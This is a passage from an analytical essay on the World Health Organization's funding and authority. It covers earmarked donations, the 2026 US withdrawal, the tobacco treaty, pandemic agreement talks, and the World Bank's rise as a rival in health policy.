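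Governments still kept giving WHO more to do. Between 2017 and 2021, WHO's governing bodies adopted 396 resolutions and decisions with an estimated cost of $12.3 billion, but provided no money for any of them. The 2020–2021 budget was 99% funded overall, but shortfalls in individual offices and programmes totalled $615 million, according to WHO's *Rationale*. Headquarters received 192% of what it had planned to spend on essential health services, while the African office received 20% of its budget for reducing risks to health. Even during the pandemic, health emergencies were among the least funded areas of WHO's regular work.

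Member states were the largest group of voluntary donors throughout 2010–2021, and Iwunna and colleagues found that the share from philanthropies fell from 24% in 2016 to 17% in 2020. Governments therefore did more of the earmarking than foundations. National rules oblige many aid agencies to tie their gifts to their own country's priorities, so governments did not always earmark to gain control. WHO gives these rules as one reason why more voluntary money from governments would not replace higher dues.

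### The same payers at four organisations

If rich governments keep WHO's dues low to gain control, they should also favour organisations that give donors more control from the start. Clinton and Sridhar compared WHO with the World Bank, the Global Fund and Gavi, and found that much the same donors fund all of them.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Gates Foundation | Who advises the board on proposals |
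|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2012 | 21% | 12% | 24% | Senior managers |
| World Bank fund for the poorest countries, 2012–2014 | 16% | 15% | Cannot contribute | Senior managers |
| Global Fund, 2000–2013 | 31% | 8% | 4% | Independent experts |
| Gavi, 2000–2013 | 12% | 17% | 25% | Independent experts |

WHO, the World Bank and the Global Fund differed more in how much control donors had over the money than in who the donors were. Donors earmarked 93% of voluntary contributions to WHO in 2014–2015. Clinton and Sridhar found little evidence that donors had tightened control over the World Bank's main funds, though donors earmarked about $5 billion through separate trust funds in 2012. Donors to the Global Fund seldom need to earmark money, because it works only on three diseases. Its board had eight seats for donor governments and seven for developing countries when Sridhar and Woods described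 it, whereas eight governments have about 4% of the votes at WHO.

The new organisations also publish detailed accounts of their grants, and their expert panels advise the board directly, so donors depend less on what the staff tell them. Clinton and Sridhar see a general shift towards short-term funding, narrow mandates and boards that include non-state members. They think the same donors gain influence by earmarking money at WHO and building organisations elsewhere.

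Clinton and Sridhar's explanation includes WHO's own faults. An independent evaluation graded WHO weak on financial management, cost-consciousness and public disclosure, and they read its unstable funding as a sign that donors do not trust it. A government might therefore earmark its gifts because it fears waste, even if it has no objection to the Assembly's priorities. But a donor that feared only waste could ask for audits and reports and let WHO choose the disease. Most of WHO's donors also specify which programme to fund, which suggests that they care about priorities too.

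### The attempt to raise dues

COVID-19 gave governments a strong reason to reconsider. In January 2021 the Executive Board set up a working group of member states on WHO's finances, chaired by Björn Kümmel of Germany. An independent panel on the pandemic wanted dues to cover 67% of the base budget, which pays for WHO's regular programmes and excludes polio and emergency appeals. The news site Health Policy Watch reported at the start of 2022 that the group still could not agree on an increase. In May the Assembly settled on the 50% target, to be reached in steps by 2030–2031.

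News reports often exaggerate this as a rise from 16% to 50%, because they compare a share of the whole approved budget in 2020–2021 with a share of the base budget only.

Governments in the World Health Assembly have so far approved two 20% increases in their assessed contributions to WHO, the first in May 2023 (PAHO, *Member States approve 20% increase in assessed contributions for WHO*, 2023) and the second in May 2025 (WHO, 2025). African governments backed the second increase. China resisted it because a new assessment scale was already raising its contribution, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

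The article projected annual dues of $692.9 million for 2026 if the United States stayed and $537.4 million if it left. The amounts for the two-year budget are double these.

| 2026–2027 | Dues | Share of $4.2 billion base budget | Share of $6.2 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the United States | $1,386 million | 33% | 22% |
| Without the United States | $1,075 million | 26% | 17% |

Health Policy Watch's projection puts dues at 17% of the total budget after two increases of 20%, barely above the 16% of 2020–2021. The American departure cancelled about 70% of the extra money, although the remaining members together now owe nearly 50% more than they did before the reform. Health Policy Watch elsewhere puts dues at 40% of the base budget, which is hard to reconcile with its own projection.

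The target has become much harder to reach. Half of the present base budget is $2.1 billion. If the United States had kept paying, two more increases of about 23% would have been enough. Without it, the other members would have to raise dues by about 40% for 2028–2029 and again for 2030–2031.

### The American withdrawal

The American withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*, a journal article, puts American payments for 2022–2023 at $218 million in dues and $1.065 billion in voluntary contributions, most of them earmarked. About five-sixths of what WHO lost was therefore money the United States had not been obliged to give.

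WHO cut jobs as well as its budget. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites internal documents that Reuters obtained. WHO had 9,401 staff in early 2025, and the documents show 2,371 departures, some voluntary, equal to a quarter of that workforce. Headquarters went from 76 departments to 34.

No other government has replaced the United States. The development news service Devex calculated in 2025 that all the other donor governments would need to at least double their contributions to make up the loss. China now owes the most in dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025. China's vice-premier promised an extra $500 million over five years at the May 2025 Assembly. 林 found no record of any payment 17 months later, though China might still pay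 towards the end of the five years. That leaves the Gates Foundation as the largest voluntary donor.

Other foundations have also pledged money to WHO. *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* (Chakamba, 2025) describes $170 million of new pledges in May 2025 as coming from member states. But Pharmaceutical Technology (2025) lists $57 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation and $13 million from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation among them, together about two-fifths of the total.

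By November 2026, WHO's Director-General was describing the organisation as "stabilised", according to Boursorama's *OMS* (2026). Seven candidates were competing to succeed him. One of them, the Indonesian health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, said in CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* that dues should supply more than half of the budget. He said this would cost each country only tens of thousands of dollars. That may be true of the smallest members, but raising dues to half of even the base budget would take another $500 million a year, an average of more than $2.5 million per member.

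The Assembly has also set up a task force, co-chaired by Germany and China, on reforming the wider system of health organisations. UA.News' *Do 2030 roku pomoc zdrowotna może spaść o 55% względem szczytu pandemii* reports that the task force is drafting a plan to align international funding with countries' own priorities. Its terms do not allow it to review the organisations' mandates or recommend mergers, so it cannot propose returning to WHO a task that has gone to another organisation.

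### Whether governments chose freely

The Assembly froze dues in 1980 and 1993, before the Gates Foundation existed, so the foundation cannot have persuaded governments to do it. Other outsiders may have influenced those governments. The United States withheld some of its dues in the 1980s, and Clinton and Sridhar report that most observers saw this as a protest against WHO's list of essential medicines, which American drug companies publicly opposed. If the companies' complaints led to the decision, the industry used a government's dues to put pressure on WHO.

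The same doubt applies to recent gifts. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues found that the foundation has close links with the British, French and German governments, so a German grant for vaccines could reflect the foundation's advice rather than the views of German voters or the judgement of German officials. WHO's accounts would not show which. Recording the grant as the government's choice may therefore hide an outsider's influence, but crediting the foundation assumes that the government would otherwise have done something else.

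The two explanations are easier to tell apart when the foundation and a government want different things. The foundation says it wants governments to fund WHO fully, yet the United States left WHO and several European governments cut aid. Governments clearly decide for themselves how much to give. No comparable disagreement has come to light over which diseases the money should go to, though that question matters more for agenda-setting.

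The American exit is good evidence that one government can damage WHO's finances more than any private donor has, but weak evidence that governments give the agenda away. Other donors were cutting aid at the same time, and Budi points out that WHO's budget is still about what it was before COVID-19, so a smaller budget need not mean different priorities. Leaving also differs from the strategy Sridhar and Woods describe, since a government that quits gives up its vote and stops its earmarked gifts. The view would gain support if the United States put its money into rival organisations or direct agreements with other countries, and those countries then followed American priorities instead of WHO's.

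The remaining members' decision on dues for 2028–2029 will be a more direct test. On the usual two-year cycle, they will make it at the Assembly of May 2027. An increase near 40% would be hard to reconcile with the claim that governments prefer a weak WHO. If members reject that increase but offer the same amount in earmarked gifts, they will have shown that they can afford a stronger WHO but do not want its Assembly to decide how to spend the money.

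## The view that the body keeps its authority

On the third view, unlike the first two, WHO's authority is separate from its money, so it can keep its say over the agenda even when it has little money to allocate freely. A foundation that pays for vaccines still cannot adopt a treaty, and few governments would accept a company's judgment that an outbreak abroad is an international emergency. Outsiders who want such decisions have to go through WHO, and their gifts let WHO do more than its dues would cover.

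Bill Gates made a similar point in June 2020, after the United States first announced that it would leave WHO. According to Cheney's Devex article *'Big concerns' over Gates foundation's potential to become largest WHO donor* (2020), Gates did not see how anyone could eradicate polio without WHO. His foundation could perhaps build a network to match WHO's 150 offices, but it has no member states and would need each government's permission to work in its country.

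### Enlisting willing partners

Political scientists call it "orchestration" when a body gets outsiders to pursue its goals without being able to command them. The term comes from Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *International organizations as orchestrators*. The book's opening chapter, *Orchestration* (2015), starts from the problem that governments give intergovernmental bodies ambitious goals but narrow mandates, close supervision and little money or staff. A body in this position can look for organisations that already have similar goals and help them achieve those goals.

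The chapter distinguishes orchestration from three other ways of governing. The examples in the table are invented and involve a health body that wants governments to be open about outbreaks.

| | The body has control | The body relies on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| It deals with governments directly | Hierarchy: it orders them to report outbreaks | Collaboration: it agrees a voluntary reporting scheme with them |
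| It works through someone else | Delegation: it hires a monitoring agency, which it can dismiss | Orchestration: it supports an existing network of doctors who publish what they see |

The body can give its partners material support, such as a small grant, or it can offer ideas, guidance and recognition. It does not have to do the work itself, but it gives up control, since it cannot dismiss a partner it did not hire. In a companion article, *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott and colleagues therefore stress that the partners must be like-minded.

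WHO has both succeeded and failed at orchestration. *WHO orchestrates?* (Hanrieder, 2015) compares WHO's work on disease surveillance with its health assistance to poorer countries. The number of outside organisations grew in both fields. In surveillance they became allies, because WHO was the recognised leader and could draw on what they knew. In assistance WHO was one organisation among many, and its attempts to coordinate the others increasingly failed. Governments also used the new organisations as alternatives to WHO, which let them supervise it more tightly through contracts for single projects. Hanrieder concludes that orchestration depends jointly on whether the body leads its field, whether suitable partners exist and how closely states watch it.

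The SARS epidemic of 2003 shows how outsiders with no authority of their own made WHO less dependent on its members for surveillance. On 10 February, someone posted a question on ProMED, an email service for infectious disease specialists, about deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. China reported the outbreak to WHO the next day. The International Health Regulations, which the Assembly revised in 2005, allow WHO to act on such unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them.

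Orchestration and takeover can look alike from outside, since in both a richer organisation works on a goal the body has adopted. They differ in which side would give way in a disagreement. WHO could turn to other surveillance networks if one stopped cooperating, but it would have to shrink the polio eradication programme if the Gates Foundation stopped paying for it. The polio campaign began as something close to orchestration, but WHO now has too few alternatives to the foundation for the term to fit well.

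Abbott and colleagues found that states often welcome orchestration because it gets things done without creating strong institutions. So a body may become good at enlisting partners because its members have kept it weak. If so, the second and third views are both partly right.

### WHO's reply to its critics

Cheney asked WHO about the charge that donors influence it. Cintia Diaz-Herrera, who worked on WHO's relations with philanthropies and companies, replied with reference to the Gates Foundation that WHO's agenda had been clear for decades, "before they existed as a foundation". WHO refuses money for any activity outside the plans its member states have approved. It also describes the Gates Foundation as only one of its non-governmental donors.

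The rule on approved plans protects the members, because a donor cannot pay WHO to take up a goal the members never adopted. But a donor can still choose which goals in those plans to fund, and the rule does not make WHO decline money for a goal that already has plenty. The point about other donors is weaker, because the foundation supplied 45% of all WHO's non-governmental funding, according to figures WHO gave Cheney.

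Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University who directs a centre that collaborates with WHO, accepted that Gates could not formally set WHO's agenda as member states can. But he added that if Gates telephoned the Director-General, the Director-General "would likely be on the next plane to Seattle". Gostin thought it would be "transformational" for a private foundation to become WHO's largest donor. The United States reversed its decision to leave WHO in 2021, so his prediction was untested until the country withdrew in January 2026.

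### What depends on money and what does not

WHO's functions differ in how much they depend on money.

| Function | Main source of authority | What WHO still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties and regulations | Its constitution and the votes of its members | Meetings, lawyers, interpreters |
| Emergency declarations | The International Health Regulations | Surveillance good enough to know when to declare |
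| Standards and guidelines | Trust in its experts and their independence | Specialist staff and reviews of evidence |
| Large programmes | Money, staff and supplies | Nearly everything |

The legal powers are considerable on paper. Once the Assembly adopts a treaty, each member must decide within 18 months whether to accept it. On some technical matters, such as quarantine rules, the Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that doesn't opt out in time. The Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, after taking advice from an expert committee.

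Guidelines are not binding, but they can direct far more money than they cost to produce. In 2015 WHO recommended that everyone diagnosed with HIV start treatment at once, instead of waiting until the immune system had weakened. Most low- and middle-income countries adopted the policy within a few years. Governments and funds richer than WHO paid for the drugs, while WHO paid for the experts who wrote the guideline.

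All of these functions need money, however. A WHO that has lost a quarter of its staff still has the right to publish guidelines on every disease, but it has fewer people to write them. If a donor pays for the work on one disease, guidance on that disease is likely to appear sooner and in more detail, even if the donor never sees a draft. Defenders of WHO's authority have to show that members' dues can cover this work, as the staff's flexible money covered standards in the invented budget.

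### How WHO won a treaty against the tobacco companies

The best evidence for the third view is the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It was the first treaty WHO made under a power it had held since 1948. The treaty's opponents were a few companies whose revenues, as *The FCTC Turns 10* points out, are far larger than the economies of many poorer countries.

The World Health Assembly authorised the negotiations in May 1999, and they formally opened in October 2000. Tobacco companies' response is unusually well documented because US litigation made their internal papers public. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed over 4,500 of these documents and judged 1,366 relevant. They identified eight arguments and five tactics, mostly from British American Tobacco (BAT) files.

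Tobacco companies argued that the treaty would ruin farmers and destroy jobs, and that smoking was a worry for rich countries. Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing links to the industry, suggested bringing together academics who worked on malaria to "create tensions" between poorer and richer countries. BAT's chairman told the World Economic Forum in 1999 that the "real issues" in developing countries were matters such as malnutrition and sanitation. The companies also claimed that the treaty would break trade rules and infringe national sovereignty, and warned other industries that they might be next.

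BAT also attacked WHO's authority directly, arguing that tobacco was not a cross-border problem and so lay outside WHO's competence. Two legal analyses commissioned by BAT concluded that WHO was entitled to negotiate the treaty, but the company kept raising the question.

The companies expected to need more than argument. A consultancy working for Philip Morris sorted governments into those leading the effort, those supporting it, those that might swing either way and those that might block or weaken it. Lobbyists then concentrated on Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia. They urged governments to involve their trade and finance ministries, which were likely to be more sympathetic than health ministries. They also had an association of tobacco growers speak for them. A BAT manager wrote that the growers should appear to work at "extreme arms length" while BAT stayed in the "driver's seat".

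The companies and their allies also tried to delay the treaty. They asked for more consultation, more evidence and studies of the economic impact, and offered a voluntary code against youth smoking as an alternative. They also looked for allies in other intergovernmental bodies, including the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Food and Agriculture Organization. When WHO presented its proposal to the UN Economic and Social Council in July 1999, tobacco-growing countries objected strongly, and WHO had to discuss the economic consequences with these other bodies. If one of them had taken over the issue, WHO would have been at step 2 on the scale of displacement.

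In 2002 a joint report by WHO and the WTO found that none of the measures proposed for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control was inherently inconsistent with trade rules. The World Health Assembly adopted the treaty unanimously on 21 May 2003, and it gained 168 signatories, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. It entered into force in 2005.

### Why the companies failed

WHO's voting rules made it hard for the companies to use their money to block the treaty. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, which had 192 members. Blocking one would have taken 65 votes if everyone voted, but the companies' most useful allies were four governments. Other states wanted the treaty for their own reasons. *State Support* names Canada as a strong supporter, and says Brazil and Thailand had made progress against smoking at home and saw a chance to extend their influence abroad.

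The form of the treaty also helped, because a government could support the principle without first settling every rule. The treaty sets out general duties and leaves some details to later protocols, which states can join separately. *Non-communicable diseases and global health governance* presents this design as a deliberate response to worries about sovereignty and trade and to pressure from the industry.

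WHO had outside partners too. Its member states funded and instructed it to help campaigners form an alliance, which coordinated non-governmental organisations at the negotiations. This was orchestration in the full sense, because the members had chosen the goal and paid to find allies for it. The World Bank was also an ally: it backed the treaty, and its 1999 report undercut the economic argument against tobacco control.

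The tobacco companies had a bad reputation and disagreed among themselves. *New century* recounts that an expert committee convened by WHO found that they had subverted WHO's work. Philip Morris publicly emphasised its common ground with WHO while privately seeking allies who could oppose the treaty more aggressively than it could. BAT and the others opposed the treaty openly.

A single case cannot show which of these causes mattered most. Company files are also better evidence of what the companies planned than of what they achieved, though the companies did have some success. Russia and Turkey rejected proposals to give the treaty precedence over trade agreements, and the final text has no such clause. Delegates usually tried to settle the wording by consensus, which gave a few determined governments more influence than a vote would have.

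The treaty is also a poor test of the view that large funders take over the agenda, because WHO did not depend on money from the tobacco companies that opposed it. The case shows that a rich industry could not stop WHO by lobbying its member states, but it does not show that WHO could have defied a donor that paid for half of its tobacco programme.

The tobacco industry has argued that WHO should concentrate on infectious diseases in poor countries. Weishaar and colleagues observe that the United States and the United Kingdom have periodically put similar pressure on WHO. The Gates Foundation's grants favour the same diseases. This does not imply that the governments or the foundation took the idea from tobacco companies. But delegates who could dismiss the argument when it came from BAT may find it harder to dismiss when it comes from a government or foundation that pays for WHO's work.

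### What the treaty changed

After 2003 the industry shifted its focus to national laws. *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* describes voluntary agreements with governments, as well as attempted bribery and intimidation. Article 5.3 of the treaty already covered some of these tactics, since it requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests".

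By 2015 the WHO tobacco treaty had 180 parties, and of the 168 that had reported, 135 had adopted or strengthened tobacco legislation after ratifying it, according to *WHO's first global health treaty* (Nikogosian and da Costa e Silva, 2015). Some would have done so without the treaty. The United States signed it but has never ratified it.

Courts have used the treaty too. In *The impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Zhou, Liberman and Ricafort (2018) reviewed 96 decisions on legal challenges to tobacco laws and found that 45 cited the treaty. Governments won most of the cases whether or not the decision cited it, so the count alone doesn't show that the treaty changed the results.

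Tobacco control suits a body with legal authority and little money because the main remedies are taxes, advertising bans and warning labels, which governments can impose without a large grant. Malaria control requires bed nets and medicines, which a law cannot supply to a country that cannot afford them. WHO's authority should therefore count for more where the remedy is a rule than where somebody has to buy and deliver something.

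### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

A pandemic treaty needs medical supplies as well as rules. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex on the exchange of pathogens for vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments that share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses want a guarantee that they will get some of the products companies develop from this material.

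Member states began negotiating the annex in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, the May 2026 Assembly. The Assembly extended the deadline to May 2027, or to an earlier special session, as PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no agreed text. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex.

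The dispute is mainly between richer and poorer governments. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. WHO would then struggle to hold a company to its obligations, because it would not know who had used the data. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article from the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that delegates were still discussing in September what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

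The talks partly support the third view, because governments on both sides chose to negotiate at WHO even while its budget was shrinking. But WHO makes no vaccines, so the value of its treaty depends on the companies that make them and the governments that can regulate those companies.

### Real authority or an empty title

WHO could keep every power in its constitution and still lose its agenda-setting role if its formal decisions stopped affecting where money and effort go. The 2013 action plan on non-communicable diseases, which members adopted but few donors funded, came close to this.

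If the WHO has kept its authority, governments or donors should change their plans because of its decisions and accept some loss in doing so. The tobacco laws and the spread of immediate HIV treatment are reasonable evidence of this, but a resolution that approves what funders have already started is not. Opposition also suggests authority, since the tobacco companies would probably not have spent years fighting a treaty they expected governments to ignore.

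Emergency declarations have a more mixed record. Only WHO could declare COVID-19 an international emergency, and it did so on 30 January 2020. But many governments made few preparations over the following weeks, and many restricted travel against its advice.

WHO's constitution lists technical assistance and work to eradicate diseases among its functions, alongside treaties and standards. This weakens a possible defence of WHO, that treaties and standards are its real job and so the loss of large programmes matters little. Gatti agrees that a rival does less damage when it takes on a leading organisation's peripheral tasks than when it takes on core ones, but WHO's defenders cannot call each function peripheral once WHO has lost it. Hanrieder (2020) argues in *Priorities, partners, politics* that WHO's effectiveness ultimately depends on its members' support for public authority in global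 health, which implies that its legal powers are useful only to the extent that governments are willing to act on them.

The three views differ on whether a richer rival's lead lasts. If funders take over the agenda, the rival should stay ahead for as long as it outspends the body. If governments give the agenda away, the rival's lead should last until they prefer another organisation. If the body keeps its authority, the rival should eventually need the body's cooperation and give up some of its lead.

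The three views also differ on which functions would move. On the first, even standards and guidelines would drift towards donors' interests, because donors pay the people who write them. On the second, governments would move the functions they most want to control. On the third, large programmes would leave the body, while treaties, emergency powers and standards would stay.

The remaining disagreement is over whether money is the decisive resource. The first view is right only if money is decisive. According to the second, money matters because governments decide where to send it, and according to the third, money cannot replace legal standing or trust. All three could be wrong if an outsider can displace a body by controlling something else that everyone needs, such as the technology.

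## Whether a richer rival can replace the body: the World Bank and WHO

The World Bank is the best test of how far displacement can go, because it was richer than WHO and lent money to many of the governments that WHO advised. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, it had more influence than WHO over health policy in poor countries. It later lost much of that lead, so the case also helps in judging whether displacement lasts.

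### Alma-Ata and a cheaper alternative

In September 1978 WHO and UNICEF brought delegates from 134 governments to Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, to agree on an approach called primary health care. The historian Cueto (2004) calls the meeting a small Soviet victory in the Cold War. China had first suggested the conference, but the Soviet Union offered $2 million towards it if it was held on Soviet soil, and China stayed away.

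The delegates approved the Declaration of Alma-Ata by acclamation. In it, they criticised expensive medical technology, overspecialised staff and top-down health campaigns. They asked governments to train lay health workers, involve communities in running their own care, and combine medicine with better housing, safe water and education. The declaration also included the goal of "Health for All by the Year 2000", which Halfdan Mahler, WHO's Director-General from 1973 to 1988, had already proposed. The World Health Assembly endorsed the declaration in 1979, making primary health care WHO's official agenda.

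That same year the Rockefeller Foundation held a small conference at its centre in Bellagio, Italy, where participants discussed a paper by Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren. The two had ranked the diseases of poor countries by how common they were, how much illness and death they caused and how feasible they were to control. As an interim strategy, they proposed a few cheap measures against the worst diseases, which they called selective primary health care, and they did not openly criticise Alma-Ata.

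Donors soon settled on four measures, known as GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. The package did not cover acute respiratory infections, though they killed many infants in poor countries. Treating them was thought to require antibiotics, which health workers without a medical degree could not legally give in many places.

Kenneth Newell, who had helped design primary health care at WHO, called the selective version a "counter-revolution". Critics thought it ignored the social causes of disease and revived top-down campaigns. *The 2018 Astana Declaration on Primary Health Care, is it useful?* agrees that selective programmes took decisions away from communities, but adds that they quickly reached high coverage. In Colombia, where the government made vaccination a national crusade, the share of infants protected against diphtheria, whooping cough and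 tetanus rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990.

WHO's rivals exploited a practical weakness in its plan. Nobody had worked out who would pay for primary health care, and WHO had little money of its own to train health workers or build health centres. Some WHO staff proposed measurable targets, such as an infant mortality rate below 50 per 1,000 births, but most supporters of the plan avoided them. With a vaccination campaign, by contrast, donors could see what it would cost and count the children it reached. As a result, many Latin American health ministries opened an underfunded primary care programme and concentrated on one or two of the GOBI measures.

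### Who led the change

Gatti writes that the World Bank led the coalition, including UNICEF and the Rockefeller Foundation, that backed selective care. Other historians give the Bank a smaller role.

| Account | Who started it | The Bank's part |
|---|---|---|
| Gatti | The World Bank | Leader |
| Cueto | The Rockefeller Foundation | Its president, Robert McNamara, was one of several agency heads who helped to organise the conference |
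| *Health systems frameworks in their political context* | The Ford and Rockefeller foundations | Gave assistance |

Cueto worked from archives and interviews, and *Health systems frameworks in their political context* broadly supports him. Cueto also credits UNICEF with advancing the idea after James Grant became its director in January 1980. Kanazawa (2020), in *Disease in a Debt Crisis*, places Grant at Bellagio as UNICEF's director, but by Cueto's dates Grant did not yet hold the post.

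Kanazawa found in the World Bank's archives that its health staff had misgivings about Mahler's plan, but that "Health for All" gave the Bank and WHO a common framework until the mid-1980s. This makes it doubtful that the Bank led the opposition from 1979. Most likely, a foundation promoted the alternative to Mahler's plan, UNICEF turned it into programmes, and the Bank later backed it with loans. The Bank's money therefore cannot explain the first challenge to WHO's agenda, which began with a journal article and a small conference.

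### How the Bank gained the lead

Until the late 1960s the World Bank lent mainly for dams, roads and factories. McNamara, its president from 1968 to 1981, wanted it to meet poor people's basic needs as well. The Bank first lent for family planning in 1970 and first lent for basic health services in 1981, to Tunisia. By 1988 it had approved 45 health projects, half of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

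The debt crises of the 1980s gave the Bank a second means of influence. Governments that could not pay their foreign debts asked for structural adjustment loans, which the Bank granted in return for changes in economic policy. According to Gatti, the conditions also required governments to charge patients for public health services, contract with private hospitals and promote private insurance. Finance ministries negotiated these loans, while WHO worked mainly with health ministries. WHO could advise a government against charging fees, but it could not offer a loan to replace the Bank's.

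The Bank was divided over this policy. Kanazawa found that the Bank's health department shared WHO's concern about the cuts in health spending that came with loans from the International Monetary Fund and the Bank's main lending arm. Even so, the two groups of health experts were each other's harshest critics. Bank staff thought WHO made promises it could not keep, and WHO kept its distance because it resented the Bank's growing influence.

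Brown, Cueto and Fee (2006) report in *A transição de saúde pública ‘internacional’ para ‘global’* that by 1990 the Bank's health lending exceeded WHO's entire budget. Gatti puts the Bank's commitments to health, nutrition and population at about $2.35 billion by the mid-1990s, twice WHO's grants. This comparison overstates the gap, since governments had to repay most of the Bank's money. The $2.35 billion may also reflect an unusually large year. *Investing in Health* (Johnston and Stout, 1999), an evaluation by the Bank's own staff, gives average commitments of $1.3 billion a year.

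Rich governments helped put the Bank in this position. Kanazawa cites Nitsan Chorev's argument that the main cause of the change was the Reagan administration, which thought developing countries had too much say in UN forums, including WHO. It preferred to work through the Bank, partly to ensure that those countries repaid American banks. If Chorev is right, the Bank's lead supports the view that governments give the agenda away, because the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, chose the organisation where it had the most votes.

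### The price of a year of healthy life

In 1993 the Bank devoted its annual *World Development Report* to health for the first time, under the title *Investing in Health*. The report found that health systems misallocated money, deployed staff badly, gave the poor unequal access and cost more every year. It proposed that private providers should compete to deliver most care, while governments paid for a limited set of services. Governments should choose these services according to how much disease a problem caused and how cheaply they could reduce it.

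The report measured disease in DALYs, which count both early death and illness. Dividing a programme's cost by the DALYs it prevents gives the cost of each year of healthy life gained, which lets a ministry compare very different programmes.

Suppose a health ministry can spend $1 million on either a vaccination campaign or a group of village clinics. The clinics would save fewer lives, but they would spare 20,000 people one year of illness each, with a disability weight of 0.2.

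| | Vaccination campaign | Village clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| DALYs from deaths prevented | 500 children × 60 years = 30,000 | 100 adults × 40 years = 4,000 |
| DALYs from illness prevented | 0 | 20,000 people × 1 year × 0.2 = 4,000 |
| Total DALYs prevented | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per DALY | $33 | $125 |

Without discounting, vaccination looks nearly four times as good a use of the money as the clinics. Economists often count future years for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 60 future years count as about 28, and 40 count as about 23. Vaccination then costs $72 per DALY and the clinics $158, which reduces vaccination's advantage to just over two to one without any change in who lives or dies.

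The choice of what to count as a separate programme matters even more. Suppose the clinics' staff could give the vaccines for an extra $400,000. Clinics and vaccines together would cost $1.4 million and prevent 38,000 DALYs, or about $37 per DALY. This is almost as cheap as the campaign alone, and the villages would still have clinics after the campaign ended. An analyst will tend to recommend selective care when comparing single measures, but may recommend something closer to Alma-Ata's comprehensive care when comparing whole systems.

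A minister who accepts a metric like this also accepts a view of what health policy is for, so the metric influences the agenda. The Alma-Ata Declaration called for communities to choose their own priorities, but the metric counts their participation only if it averts DALYs. It also counts a year of life the same whether a rich or a poor person gains it, so total health can improve while the gap between rich and poor widens.

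The DALY does not always favour the Bank's remedies, however. Alma-Ata's supporters also objected to city hospitals that took much of the budget and treated few people, and a calculation of cost per DALY would usually support that objection. The metric can show which services produce health cheaply but not whether a private company or the state should provide them, so the report's case for private competition needed separate evidence.

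### Weak leadership and the loss of AIDS

WHO was in a weak position to respond to the Bank. Governments had frozen its dues, and when Mahler retired in 1988 the Assembly elected Hiroshi Nakajima of Japan without the support of the United States and several European and Latin American countries. Brown and colleagues describe persistent criticism of his autocratic style, poor management and poor communication, along with accusations of favouritism and corruption. He tried to start work on tobacco and disease surveillance, but this did not win over his critics.

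AIDS was WHO's most serious failure in these years. WHO set up its Global Programme on AIDS in 1986. The programme's first director, the American doctor Jonathan Mann, quickly raised a lot of money and made the disease a political priority. Mann resigned in 1990 after falling out with Nakajima, who seemed to want to limit his role. By the mid-1990s the programme faced criticism for failing to coordinate the many UN agencies working on AIDS. Governments replaced it with UNAIDS, in which WHO was only one of several agencies.

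Kanazawa describes research that WHO and the World Bank did together in 1987 on how AIDS would affect economies and populations. The Bank then decided to work separately, because WHO hesitated over how to finance the response and wanted to control donors' access to countries. The Bank later became one of the largest funders of AIDS treatment.

The World Bank gained influence on AIDS only as a funder, since the mandate to coordinate went to UNAIDS. Gatti, however, treats AIDS as an example of leadership passing from WHO to the Bank.

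An internal WHO study in 1993 found that many governments had stopped planning their health spending and were mostly reacting to events, while health staff moved to private employers and buildings deteriorated. WHO criticised the World Bank's approach but offered no credible alternative. When the two organisations renewed a cooperation agreement in 1994, WHO's representatives complained that the Bank did not recognise the full range of WHO's work.

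### What the Bank's projects achieved

The Bank was more successful at gaining influence than at improving health systems. Gatti reports that the Bank acknowledged in 1997 that only 17% of its health projects had contributed to development objectives and only 44% were likely to be sustainable. Johnston and Stout's evaluation two years later gave more favourable ratings.

| Rating by the Bank's evaluators | All 107 health projects completed 1975–1998 | Those completed 1997–1998 |
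|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory outcome | 64% | 79% |
| Likely to be sustainable | About half | About two-thirds |
| Substantial institutional development | 22% | 25% |

The 17% is hard to reconcile with the 64%. It may come from a stricter test, such as whether a project had strengthened the institutions that run a health system. Johnston and Stout also found low scores on that measure. They note that the Bank usually completed the physical parts of its projects, which hid its difficulty in changing policies and institutions. Their main advice was that the Bank should improve its work in health before trying to expand it.

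These results limit what one can infer from the Bank's loan conditions, because a government might agree to a reform to get the money and then make few lasting changes. Some conditions, however, needed little institutional capacity. A clinic can start charging fees within weeks, but a fair system for exempting poor patients takes years to build. This may explain why research from three continents, cited by Gatti, links the Bank's reforms to worse access for the poor even though the Bank's evaluators found little institutional change.

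### Four ways to answer a rival

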